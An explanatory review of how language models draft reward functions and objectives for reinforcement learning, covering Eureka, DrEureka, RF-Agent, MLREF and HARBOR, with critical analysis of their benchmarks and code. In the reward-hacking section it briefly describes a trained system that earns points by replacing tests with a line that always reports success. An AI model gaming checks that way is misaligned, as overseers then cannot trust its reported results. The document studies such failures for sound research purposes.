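# Language models writing reward functions and objectives for other AI systems

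## How one AI system comes to write another's objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train robot controllers in simulation, and AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots. For most of the field's history, a person decided what earned a high score, typically an engineer writing a few lines of code. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly given a language model a description of the task in ordinary words and had it write the scoring scheme that a second system trains on. The scoring scheme, in whatever form, is the *objective*. The language model that drafts it is the *writer model*, and the system that trains on it is the *trained system*.

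### Rewards and policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In this simplified example, a policy is just a list of the rooms it cleans. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and training searches for the policy with the largest total reward. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a total of 4. In longer tasks, the total usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

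The most faithful reward for this job would be 1 when the whole house is clean and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is *sparse*, and it is hard to learn from because a robot that starts by moving at random may never clean the whole house, and so may never receive a reward other than 0. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up dust or moving nearer to a dirty room. This is called *reward shaping*, and the result is a shaped or dense reward.

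Shaping can change what the best policy is. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward to help it learn to ride toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting that reward. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Each state *s* is assigned a number Φ(*s*), its potential (for the robot, perhaps minus the distance to the nearest dirty room), and a step from *s* to *s′* earns an extra reward of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to a total that depends only on the starting state, so circling gains nothing and the best policy stays the same. Most shaping in practice doesn't follow this form, and neither do the model-written rewards that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*,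 so these rewards carry no such guarantee.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Any reward the designer writes down is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the proxy reward but fails to achieve the real aim or works against it. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

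For the cleaning robot, a small change to the proxy reward can make it harmful. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless in the sense that no policy change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Rounding the rooms' values can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a flat reward of 1 per room is harmless. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the flat reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) over cleaning the kitchen alone.

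Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that when the set of policies includes every one that may choose its actions partly by chance, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Hackability is a weak property for a proxy to have, because one oppositely ranked pair is enough, and training may never go near it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces does good or harm.

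In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so a designer who watched only the training score would have seen steady progress. They sorted the flaws into three types, a scheme that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also cites. If the task were cleaning a house, giving too little reward for the kitchen would be *misweighting*. Rewarding dust in the bag when the aim is a clean floor would be an *ontological* error, because it measures a different thing, and inspecting only the attic would be an error of *scope*.

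### The reward design problem

One can treat the choice of a reward as a search problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set it up that way, and later work on model-written rewards took over their framework. In the version that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use, the problem has four parts:

- a world model *M*, which lists the possible states and actions and specifies how actions change states;
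- a space 𝓡 of candidate reward functions;
- a learning algorithm *A*, which turns a reward function *R* into a policy *A*(*R*);
- a fitness function *F*, which gives a finished policy a single score.

The designer searches 𝓡 for the *R* that maximizes *F*(*A*(*R*)). The designer may query *F* by submitting a policy and getting a number back, but the trained system never trains on *F* directly.

A second function is useful because the best reward to learn from can differ from *F*, which measures what one cares about. Singh and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with two boxes. Food sat only in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. *F* counted meals. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, and the best ones favoured having a box half open as well as eating. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000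 of the agent's 20,000 steps. A reward that counted only meals gave the agent nothing to learn from during that time, while an agent with the best reward practised finding and opening the boxes and could eat as soon as food arrived. Some other candidates made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time instead of stopping to eat, and the researchers needed *F* to tell these from the good ones.

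The choice of *R* therefore depends on *F*, which has to come from somewhere. In the box world, the researchers chose it. In Eureka, where GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, *F* came with the benchmark. For the twenty two-handed manipulation tasks, it was a yes-or-no test of success that people had already written. GPT-4 searched for *R*, but people still defined success. That division works when success is easy to check. We can tell whether a robot hand has passed an object across or dropped it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a reply to a worried patient is considerate.

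### Why people handed the drafting over

Writing rewards by hand is slow, and people are rather bad at it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. That figure is hard to reconcile with a sample of 24, since 21 people would make 88% and 22 would make 92%. On the questionnaire, four of the 24 reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves at most 83%, though the general picture still holds.

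More telling evidence comes from an experiment in the same paper, in which Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent to eat as often as possible on a small grid. Food lay in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy, in at least one layout of the grid, was not the one they intended.

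One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. These values seem to rank the situations sensibly, but the agent's rewards are added up over 200 steps. It gets 0.3 a step for standing at the water, so the best policy is to go on drinking indefinitely. Most participants (83%) graded situations one at a time like this, and only 30% remarked that rewards accumulate. The sample was mostly students, 17 of them doctoral and 7 undergraduate, so experienced engineers might do better, but the task was also far simpler than anything they work on.

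A reward function that works may also stop working when the learning algorithm or its settings change. The same researchers compared 5,196 reward functions for the grid under different settings of the learning algorithm, and the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated. One reward function scored 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. This is why the reward design problem includes the learning algorithm. It also adds work, because changing the algorithm can mean repeating a finished search for a reward function.

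Designing reward functions was already mostly trial and error, and a language model can write dozens of candidates in the time an engineer needs for one. When the system being trained is itself a language model, the prompts cover every subject people ask about, and a good answer about tax law has little in common with a good answer about a rash. Writing separate criteria for each of many thousands of prompts would take a large staff of specialists.

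### From judging to writing

In an early step in this direction, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (*Reward Design with Language Models*, 2023) used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, in place of a written reward function. They prompted it with a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a short phrase), the outcome of the agent's latest episode in words, and a question asking whether that outcome met the objective. A small program converted GPT-3's yes-or-no answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

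The hardest of the three tasks was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to bargain in a given style, such as stubborn or versatile. Given three examples with short explanations, GPT-3 made judgments that matched the researchers' hidden definition of the style 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a conventional classifier given the same examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments showed the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true definition. In a pilot, ten users each picked or invented a style. On a five-point scale, they rated the agent trained for their style at 3.72 and an agent trained for the opposite style at 1.56. The pilot was small and the yes-or-no reward was coarse, but it showed that a few sentences could replace a reward function that nobody knew how to write.

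In that system the user stated the objective and GPT-3 applied it, which is different from writing one. The *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling a model that judges behaviour an implicit reward designer and a model that produces the reward function an explicit one. A judging model has to run throughout training, and its standard stays inside the model, where people can probe it only case by case. A written reward function exists before training begins. People can read and debug it, and it needs no further calls to the model. If it contains a mistake, the trained system encounters that mistake in every episode until someone fixes it.

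Written objectives take three main forms. **Code** reads quantities such as positions and speeds from a simulator and returns a number, as in Eureka. A **rubric** is a list of weighted criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a grader uses to check a language model's answer. For example, an answer might earn five points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. **Principles**, the most general form, are statements meant to govern all of a model's behaviour. A set of principles is called a *constitution*, after Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the company Anthropic in which people wrote the principles and a model applied them.

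Unlike code, rubrics and principles need a model to interpret them, so language models both write the criteria and apply them. These may be different models, with one writing the criteria and another, the *verifier*, deciding whether an answer meets them.

### What can go missing along the way

What people want now reaches the trained system through several steps, and part of it can be lost at each one: people put it into an instruction, the writer model drafts an objective from that instruction, a simulator or verifier applies the objective, and the system is trained on the results.

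People often cannot put what they want into an instruction. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, someone dividing a sum of money could easily say which splits feel fair but would struggle to name a cut-off of 32.4%. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Someone who asks a robot to clean the house is unlikely to add that it should not throw away the post.

The writer model can then misread a good instruction. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write shaping rewards for grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two faults recurred in first drafts. One was *reward flooding*, where small rewards add up whether or not the agent finishes the task. In the other, the code was based on a mistake about the environment's interface, such as what a given field or action meant. In a task that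 required crossing a gap in a field of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with the model's first draft, although results varied a good deal between runs. In one of the key-and-door tasks, almost all the variation in success came from differences between the model's drafts rather than between training runs. The instructions were partly at fault. The first drafts came from a basic prompt, and adding a standing list of known faults to it closed much of the gap between first drafts and revised ones.

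A reward function written as code is applied exactly as written, though it can score only what the simulator exposes. A language model used as a verifier adds its own errors. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists a bias toward answers in certain positions, a bias toward long answers, and limited reliability on complicated facts. If the verifier favours long answers, training pushes the system toward longer answers, even if the rubric never mentions length. Kwon and colleagues found that in four classic two-player games, GPT-3 could usually define a standard such as equality or total welfare correctly and still misjudge which outcomes met it. Its labels in these games were right 61% of the time.

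The last step is training, which can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is reward hacking, in which the system learns to exploit a flaw in the objective. The forum post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a system that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and gets them by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. The second, goal misgeneralisation, can happen even when the objective has no flaw. Many systems choose actions using a learned estimate of future reward, which can match the actual reward throughout training and then diverge from it in unfamiliar situations. For example, a cleaning robot trained only in houses with tiled kitchens may have learned to look for tiles, and would then ignore dirt on a wooden kitchen floor. Rereading the robot's objective would not reveal the problem, because the objective was correct.

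## How a language model writes and improves reward code

A language model's first draft of a reward function may crash, or it may run but train a robot that does the task badly. Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4, deals with this mainly by trying many drafts. GPT-4 writes the drafts, Eureka trains a policy on each one in simulation, and GPT-4 revises the draft whose policy did best.

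### One round of Eureka

GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the lines of the simulator's source code that define the variables a reward function can read, such as the height of the torso or the positions of the fingertips. A script extracts these lines, which give GPT-4 the variables' names and types. GPT-4 also receives an instruction, essentially the same for every task, to write a Python function that returns the total reward and each of its components.

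A round then has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each without sight of the others. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. The simulator trains a new policy on each working function, once, using a standard learning algorithm and the benchmark's own settings.
3. The fitness function *F* scores the trained policies, and the program picks the reward function behind the highest score.
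4. The program summarises that function's training run as text. The summary lists *F*, the episode length and the value of every reward component at about ten points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code and the summary, and writes 16 revisions.

The summary comes with advice on how to use it. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, the learning algorithm is failing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should scale it down.

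A run has five rounds, and the prompt carries over only the latest winning reward function and its summary from one round to the next. Ma and colleagues did five runs for each task, with up to 16 candidates per round, so a task could use up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate reward functions.

In one logged revision, GPT-4 changed the reward for the running humanoid. The previous reward was e raised to the forward speed, plus e raised to the height of the torso. During training, the speed component climbed from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that height was having little effect. It compressed both components by dividing speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponential, and added a penalty for energy use. The score on *F*, which measures forward speed for this task, rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

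Both the summary and the revisions improve the result. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the values of *F*, without the component values, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Generating 16 first drafts and then 16 revisions also worked better than generating 32 first drafts.

### Templates and human corrections

Language to Rewards, a slightly earlier system from 2023, gave the writer model much less freedom. As Ma and colleagues describe it, a first model query fills in a human-written template with lines such as "object1 should be close to object2". A second query turns the completed template into calls to a fixed set of human-written reward functions. For a task in which two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the method produced six terms, each rewarding a short distance between two things, such as the right thumb and the kettle's handle. The policy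 trained with these terms succeeded 7% of the time.

A template prevents many coding errors, but the model can't express anything the template's designers left out. Ma and colleagues had to build their own version of Language to Rewards to compare it with Eureka, and where possible they made its building blocks from pieces of the expert human rewards. It kept up with Eureka only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, and on complex tasks it did worse than Eureka's first round when both methods had tried the same number of rewards.

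Text2Reward (2024) and REvolve (2025) let the model write free-form code, as Eureka does, but people watching the robot provide some of the evaluation that Eureka gets from *F*. In Text2Reward, the model writes a reward from a compact description of the environment and revises it using a person's comments on the robot's behaviour. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, combines and alters them, and uses human feedback to guide the process.

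Ma and colleagues also tried human corrections on the humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one draft per round, and a person's comment replaced the training summary. The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump, and the person asked for running. GPT-4 added a term that it labelled a reward for alternating leg movements, and the robot began to waddle with its torso close to the ground. After the next revision, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next draft left out the penalty for a low torso that it had added a round earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

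The term for alternating legs doesn't measure alternation. In the printed code it is the absolute difference between two joint readings at the same instant, so a robot that holds one joint bent and the other straight earns this reward at every time step. The log doesn't show whether this caused the hopping. The corrections eventually produced a better gait. When 20 students compared videos, a large majority preferred it to the gait from the best automatically found reward, although it was a little slower. The automatic search could not favour a natural gait because *F* measured only speed.

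### What the comparison with human experts measured

The main experiment covered 29 tasks and 10 robot bodies, including a four-legged walker, a quadcopter and pairs of five-fingered hands. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and the other twenty from the two-handed manipulation benchmark. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average improvement of 52%.

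The 83% includes ties, so the share of outright wins may be smaller. In the body of the paper, Eureka matches or beats the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 of 29.

The 52% depends on how the scores are normalised. For the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues compute

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on *F*. A score of 1 means that Eureka matched the human reward. The score becomes unstable when the human reward is barely better than the sparse one, and one of the Isaac tasks, opening a cabinet drawer, is like that. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, reran the benchmark, robots opened the drawer 11% of the time with the human reward and 4% with the sparse one. Every extra seven percentage points on this task therefore counts as another whole "human". One of Eureka's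 drawer rewards scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which contains the problem, but later papers reported averages that this one task dominates.

The comparison also favored Eureka in one way and the human rewards in another. Eureka could test up to 400 candidates against *F*, the measure that later decided the comparison, while the human rewards were used as published. An engineer with 400 training runs and access to *F* would probably have improved on them too. But the benchmark's learning settings had been tuned to make the human rewards work. Booth and colleagues found that changing the settings can change the ranking of reward functions almost completely, so this tuning may have hurt Eureka's results considerably, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the advantage of testing against *F*.

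Gao and colleagues' rerun on seven of the Isaac tasks gives some idea of how much the size of the search matters. They allowed each method 80 candidates and used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Eureka still outscored the human rewards at turning an object in a robot hand (22.55 against 11.41 with one hand, 12.27 against 8.56 with another). But it scored lower than they did on both running tasks, with 5.77 against 6.75 for a four-legged "ant" and 5.44 against 5.89 for the humanoid. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it scored below the human rewards on four of the seven tasks. It is therefore fair to call Eureka "human-level" with a large search and a strong model, but not on every task with less of either.

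The human rewards were also useful as a starting point. When Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's winner with the human reward, the search produced rewards that outperformed both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. On the kettle task, a single revision raised success from 11% to 91%. The human function included the distances from the fingers to the handles and from the spout to the bucket. GPT-4 kept these distances and changed how the function scaled and weighted them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward, which fits the mistakes that Booth and colleagues' participants made.

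In one demonstration, a simulated hand spun a pen between its fingers for many cycles in a row. GPT-4 wrote the reward, and the researchers divided the training into two stages. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to pass through a fixed sequence of orientations that the researchers chose. Training on either stage alone did not produce even one full cycle.

The search uses *F* to select the winning reward code, so the winner can also conflict with the task description that GPT-4 reads. Two of the door tasks in the paper's appendix have the same printed success test, that the door-handle distance variable is below 0.5. One task is described as opening a closed door, and the other as closing an open door. Unless the appendix contains a misprint, at least one description contradicts its test.

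### Code that does not match its labels

Ma and colleagues print one reward function in full to show the kinds of revision GPT-4 makes. It is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The total is

0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × angular velocity penalty.

The last term should discourage the hand from spinning the object too fast. The code sets the penalty to 0 when the rotation speed *v* is 0.5 or less, and to exp(−5(*v* − 0.5)) above that.

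The minus sign inside the exponential makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster. Calculated from the printed code, the penalty is largest just above the threshold, where it takes 0.2 off the total reward. It falls to about 0.12 at *v* = 0.6, 0.016 at *v* = 1, and 0.001 at *v* = 1.5. A policy that gets past the narrow band of speeds just above the threshold can therefore spin the object at any higher speed with almost no penalty.

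Selection by *F* may not catch this fault. For this task, *F* counts how many times in a row the hand brings the object to within 0.1 radians of a target orientation. It does not measure speed, and a hand that spins the object quickly may even reach more targets. *F* also scores the whole function, so a faulty term survives if the other terms are good enough to beat the remaining candidates. The training summary would not show the fault either, because it reports the average value of the penalty, which is near zero both when the object turns slowly and when it turns very fast. GPT-4 could interpret the small penalty as a sign that the spinning was under control.

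A logged revision for the same kind of task contains a penalty of the same shape, but with a threshold of 5 and a steeper decline. GPT-4 described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. *F*, the measure the search uses, rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after the change, but each score came from a single training run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's rewards for this task varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1, so a rise of 1.14 could easily be luck.

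Some of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones and still scored higher, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that Eureka can discover counterintuitive design principles. One of their examples, again for turning an object in the hand, instead reflects a coding error. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers. The code multiplies each of the object's numbers by the corresponding number for the target and adds the products. The sum is 1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The code labels this sum a distance, although it measures similarity, and then takes the smaller of the sum and one minus the sum. The rotation term therefore equals 1 both for a perfect match and for an object half a turn off. Its highest value, about 1.65, goes to a perfect match stored with all four signs reversed, which represents the same orientation.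 This may be how the hand learned from the reward, which scored 1.45 on the normalised scale, well above the human one.

None of this does any harm if *F* captures everything the user wants. It matters when the user also wants something that *F* leaves out, such as gentle handling, and relies on reading the code to confirm that the reward covers it. Someone who skims this code will find a line called "angular velocity penalty" and may stop checking there. Evaluating the term at three speeds before training would have exposed the problem.

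### Better use of the search

Several methods published in 2026 try to get more out of the same number of training runs. RF-Agent replaces Eureka's sequence of winners with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a reward function with its training results, and its branches lead to revisions of it. To choose what to revise next, the program walks down the tree, at each fork taking the branch with the highest sum of three quantities:

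- the scores on *F* found along that branch so far;
- a bonus for branches it has rarely visited;
- the writer model's own estimate of how closely the reward matches the way an expert would do the task.

The last two count for less as the search goes on. At the chosen node, the model writes eight revisions of five kinds. A revision can change the structure of the reward, change only its weights, borrow from the best functions elsewhere in the tree, draw on the history of the branch, or take a deliberately different approach. Eureka discards every draft except the best one, whereas the tree search keeps weak drafts that may lead to better ones later.

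With GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates per task, RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human-written rewards on the two-handed benchmark tasks where those already worked well. On three of these tasks, Eureka and a version of REvolve without human feedback achieved less than half the success rate of the human-written rewards. Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the simulated ant, in case the models had memorised rewards for the standard ones. RF-Agent's rewards scored 0.73 and Eureka's 0.64 when the ant had to lie on its back, and 0.82 and 0.52 when it had to run to a checkpoint and return.

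*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of individual reward terms, or modules. Each reward function is a weighted sum of modules from the pool, so a useful term can be kept even when the function it first appeared in is dropped. In each round, the writer model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the program trains on three versions of the pool. It drops any version that scores too far below the best result so far. If it drops all three, it returns to the previous pool. Each module's weight combines the writer model's assessment of the module with the correlation between the module's value and *F* during training. That correlation is a rough guide, since a module's value can rise simply because the policy is improving for other reasons.

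MLREF's reported advantage over the best competing method is 25.2% on seven Isaac tasks and 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks. The first figure depends heavily on the cabinet drawer task. The table shows the average normalised scores from both papers, and its last column shows the averages recalculated from the published results without the drawer task.

| Experiment and writer model | Method | All seven tasks | Without the drawer |
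|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

Excluding the drawer task, RF-Agent still leads in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although its lead is much smaller with the stronger model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, excluding that task reverses the order and puts Eureka, the oldest method, first. MLREF's success rate on the drawer task was 99.7%, against 70.1% for RF-Agent, but this is a strong result on only one task. On the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the best average success rate, 71% against 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, but it came first on only two of the ten tasks, while Eureka came first on five. The results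 also varied widely between training runs. MLREF's final reward for one of the robot hands scored 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, so going back to an earlier pool steadies the search but doesn't make every reward it finds reliable. These results don't support a firm ranking of the three methods.

The scores in the last three rows are also a poor basis for comparison with human engineers. Liu and colleagues trained each final policy for 20,000 rounds of updates, but took the human scores from Gao and colleagues, who used the benchmark's default training length. Some of the apparent advantage over humans may come from longer training.

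Which model writes the reward code may matter more than the details of the search. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in MLREF, performance on three tasks fell to an average of 41% of its original level. Removing the module pool, the method's central idea, reduced it to 73%. Gao and colleagues found that the model and the search method mattered more equally. Excluding the drawer task, switching from Eureka to RF-Agent improved results with GPT-4o-mini about as much as switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o improved Eureka's results.

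### Finding weak terms and rewarding progress

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards* tries to find doubtful terms before spending training runs on them. In this method, which Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested on the same 29 tasks as Eureka, the writer model produces several versions of each reward term, and the program measures how similar they are, both as text and in meaning. The uncertainty of a term *R*ᵢ is

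*U*(*R*ᵢ) = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity of meaning),

and the model rewrites the terms with high uncertainty. The program then tunes the constants in each term separately by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which values are worth trying next.

A low *U* shows that the model keeps writing a term the same way, which is weak evidence that the term is correct. GPT-4 wrote the fading speed penalty in two of Eureka's printed examples. If a model made that mistake in every version of a term, the term's uncertainty would be near zero and it would not be revised.

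Mo reports an average success rate of 65.6% on the two-handed tasks, against 55.3% for Eureka, 56.9% for Text2Reward and 45.9% for the human-written rewards. On the Isaac tasks, its normalised score was 5.62, about twice that of Eureka (2.66) or Text2Reward (2.78). The Isaac average includes the cabinet drawer task, and because Mo gives only one average per benchmark, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that task. The two-handed result is better evidence, but neither result includes a measure of variation between runs.

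Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, change the form of the reward, so that much less depends on the model getting it right. The writer model first splits the task into stages such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object". It then writes a function that works out the current stage from the state *s*, and another, Φ(*s*), that measures progress through the whole task. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the reward is

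γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + a bonus if *s′* meets the success condition.

The first two terms have exactly the form that Ng and colleagues showed to be safe, with progress as the potential Φ. The best policy is therefore the same as for the success bonus alone, whatever the model writes for Φ. If Φ is badly wrong, training may still be slow or stall.

The guarantee covers optimal policies, but training usually stops before reaching one, so a misleading Φ can still do harm. Even so, early results are good. On two long tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, policies trained with GPT-4o's progress functions succeeded nearly every time, while the methods Zhang and colleagues used for comparison stayed below 15%. The model writes the plan and the progress function in a single interaction, with no search over candidates.

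### The costs that remain

For methods that search, training accounts for almost all of the expense. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, language model fees for a full search on the ant task were about $0.18 for Eureka and $0.32 for RF-Agent. The searches ran on a server with four graphics cards and took an average of 9 hours per Isaac task and 40 hours per two-handed task. Eureka's original experiments used five runs per task, each taking up to a day on eight data-centre graphics cards. Gao and colleagues state that a better search does not remove the need for repeated training. Mo reports that rewriting uncertain terms cut the number of training iterations needed to reach a given performance by 20%.

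Because each test requires another training run, the searches test each candidate only once, and a single noisy score can favour a lucky candidate over a good one. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed parts of MLREF. The weakened versions often picked rewards that scored well during the search but did worse when used for training again.

People still have to write the success test. Gao and colleagues had to define success as an orientation score above 0.9 for the ant that lies on its back, and as finishing within 0.5 of the starting point for the ant that runs out and returns. The progress method also needs a success condition for its bonus. Mo tunes each term separately, so someone must also define a performance measure for every term.

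## Model-written rewards on physical robots

Every score in the previous section comes from a simulator. A policy that will run on a real robot needs to score high on the fitness function *F* in the real world, which those searches never measure.

### Why success in simulation may not transfer

Simulators get some of the physics wrong. Isaac Gym, for example, cannot model a yoga ball that deforms under a robot's feet, so a robot learning to walk on one trains on a rigid sphere. Simulators also permit motions that would damage real hardware. A simulated motor can jerk back and forth at full power throughout training, and a policy that drives it this way may score higher than a gentler one.

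A policy can even get reward from errors in the simulation. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, simulator inaccuracies produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. A reward that grew with the reading would have rewarded the policy for triggering these errors, so the researchers asked for a speed of only about 0.25 radians per second.

A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can't depend on one set of values. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may learn nothing useful. Engineers usually set the ranges by hand.

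### DrEureka

An early attempt to hand over both jobs came from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, who had GPT-4 write the reward and choose the randomisation ranges. Their main test was to make a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, run along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka, but the task description now includes a safety instruction.
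2. A program runs the resulting policy in simulation while changing one physical property at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still performs well become the limits for that property.
3. GPT-4 reads these limits and proposes 16 sets of ranges within them, and the simulator trains new policies on each set.

Without the safety instruction, the policy ran at 1.83 m/s in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction, and before any randomisation, the policy reached 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s in reality, so choosing by simulated speed would have selected the reward that failed.

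The printed rewards suggest why. The reward written without the instruction sums a speed term and small penalties for abrupt actions and rotation. It has no term for posture, and the policy learned to drag three feet and its hip along the ground. The reward written with the instruction multiplies five terms, for speed, torso height, level posture, joint limits and smoothness. The height term is exp(−5|*z* − 0.34|), where *z* is the height of the torso in metres. A torso 20 cm too low therefore reduces the reward to 37% of its value at the target height, whatever the other terms are.

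People had already listed most of those terms in the safety instruction, which specifies the height of 0.34, a level torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4 turned the list into code and chose how to combine the terms. Ma and colleagues describe the pipeline as working "without human intervention", but this is true only after someone has written the safety instruction.

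On the real robot, the policies trained with GPT-4's ranges averaged 1.66 m/s, against 1.32 m/s for an existing human-designed reward and set of ranges. The best one reached 1.83 m/s, but the researchers could identify it only by testing all 16 on the robot. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits from the second step, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that they often triggered the motors' protective shut-off. GPT-4's choices within the limits also helped, since ranges picked at random within them gave only 0.98 m/s.

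The same method trained the robot to walk on a real yoga ball. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held its leash level to avoid supporting its weight, and for more than four minutes outdoors. The prompt again included human knowledge, this time a warning that the real ball is hollow and bouncy.

### HARBOR's agents and gates

By 2026, language models were writing much more of the training set-up than just the reward. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that starts from a simulator's code and a task description. A main agent, here Anthropic's Claude Opus with access to files and commands, divides the work among specialised agents. The work from each stage must pass an automatic check, called a *gate*, before the next stage begins.

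| Stage | What the agent does | Examples of what the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Installs the simulator and its dependencies | The software loads and finds the graphics card |
| Task | Writes the scene, starting positions, actions, observations and goal | A commanded movement produces the expected movement |
| Reward | Writes and revises the reward code | The terms combine to the stated total; after tuning, the policy's success rate reaches a target |
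| Learning algorithm | Connects a standard algorithm to the task | A short training run works and produces a video of a moving robot |
| Randomisation | Sets up the variation in physics | Each property takes the value the program drew for it |
| Tuning | Adjusts the algorithm's settings | The new settings beat the defaults |

When a check fails, the agent receives the error and the observed values and tries to repair its work. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the main agent asks the user for help.

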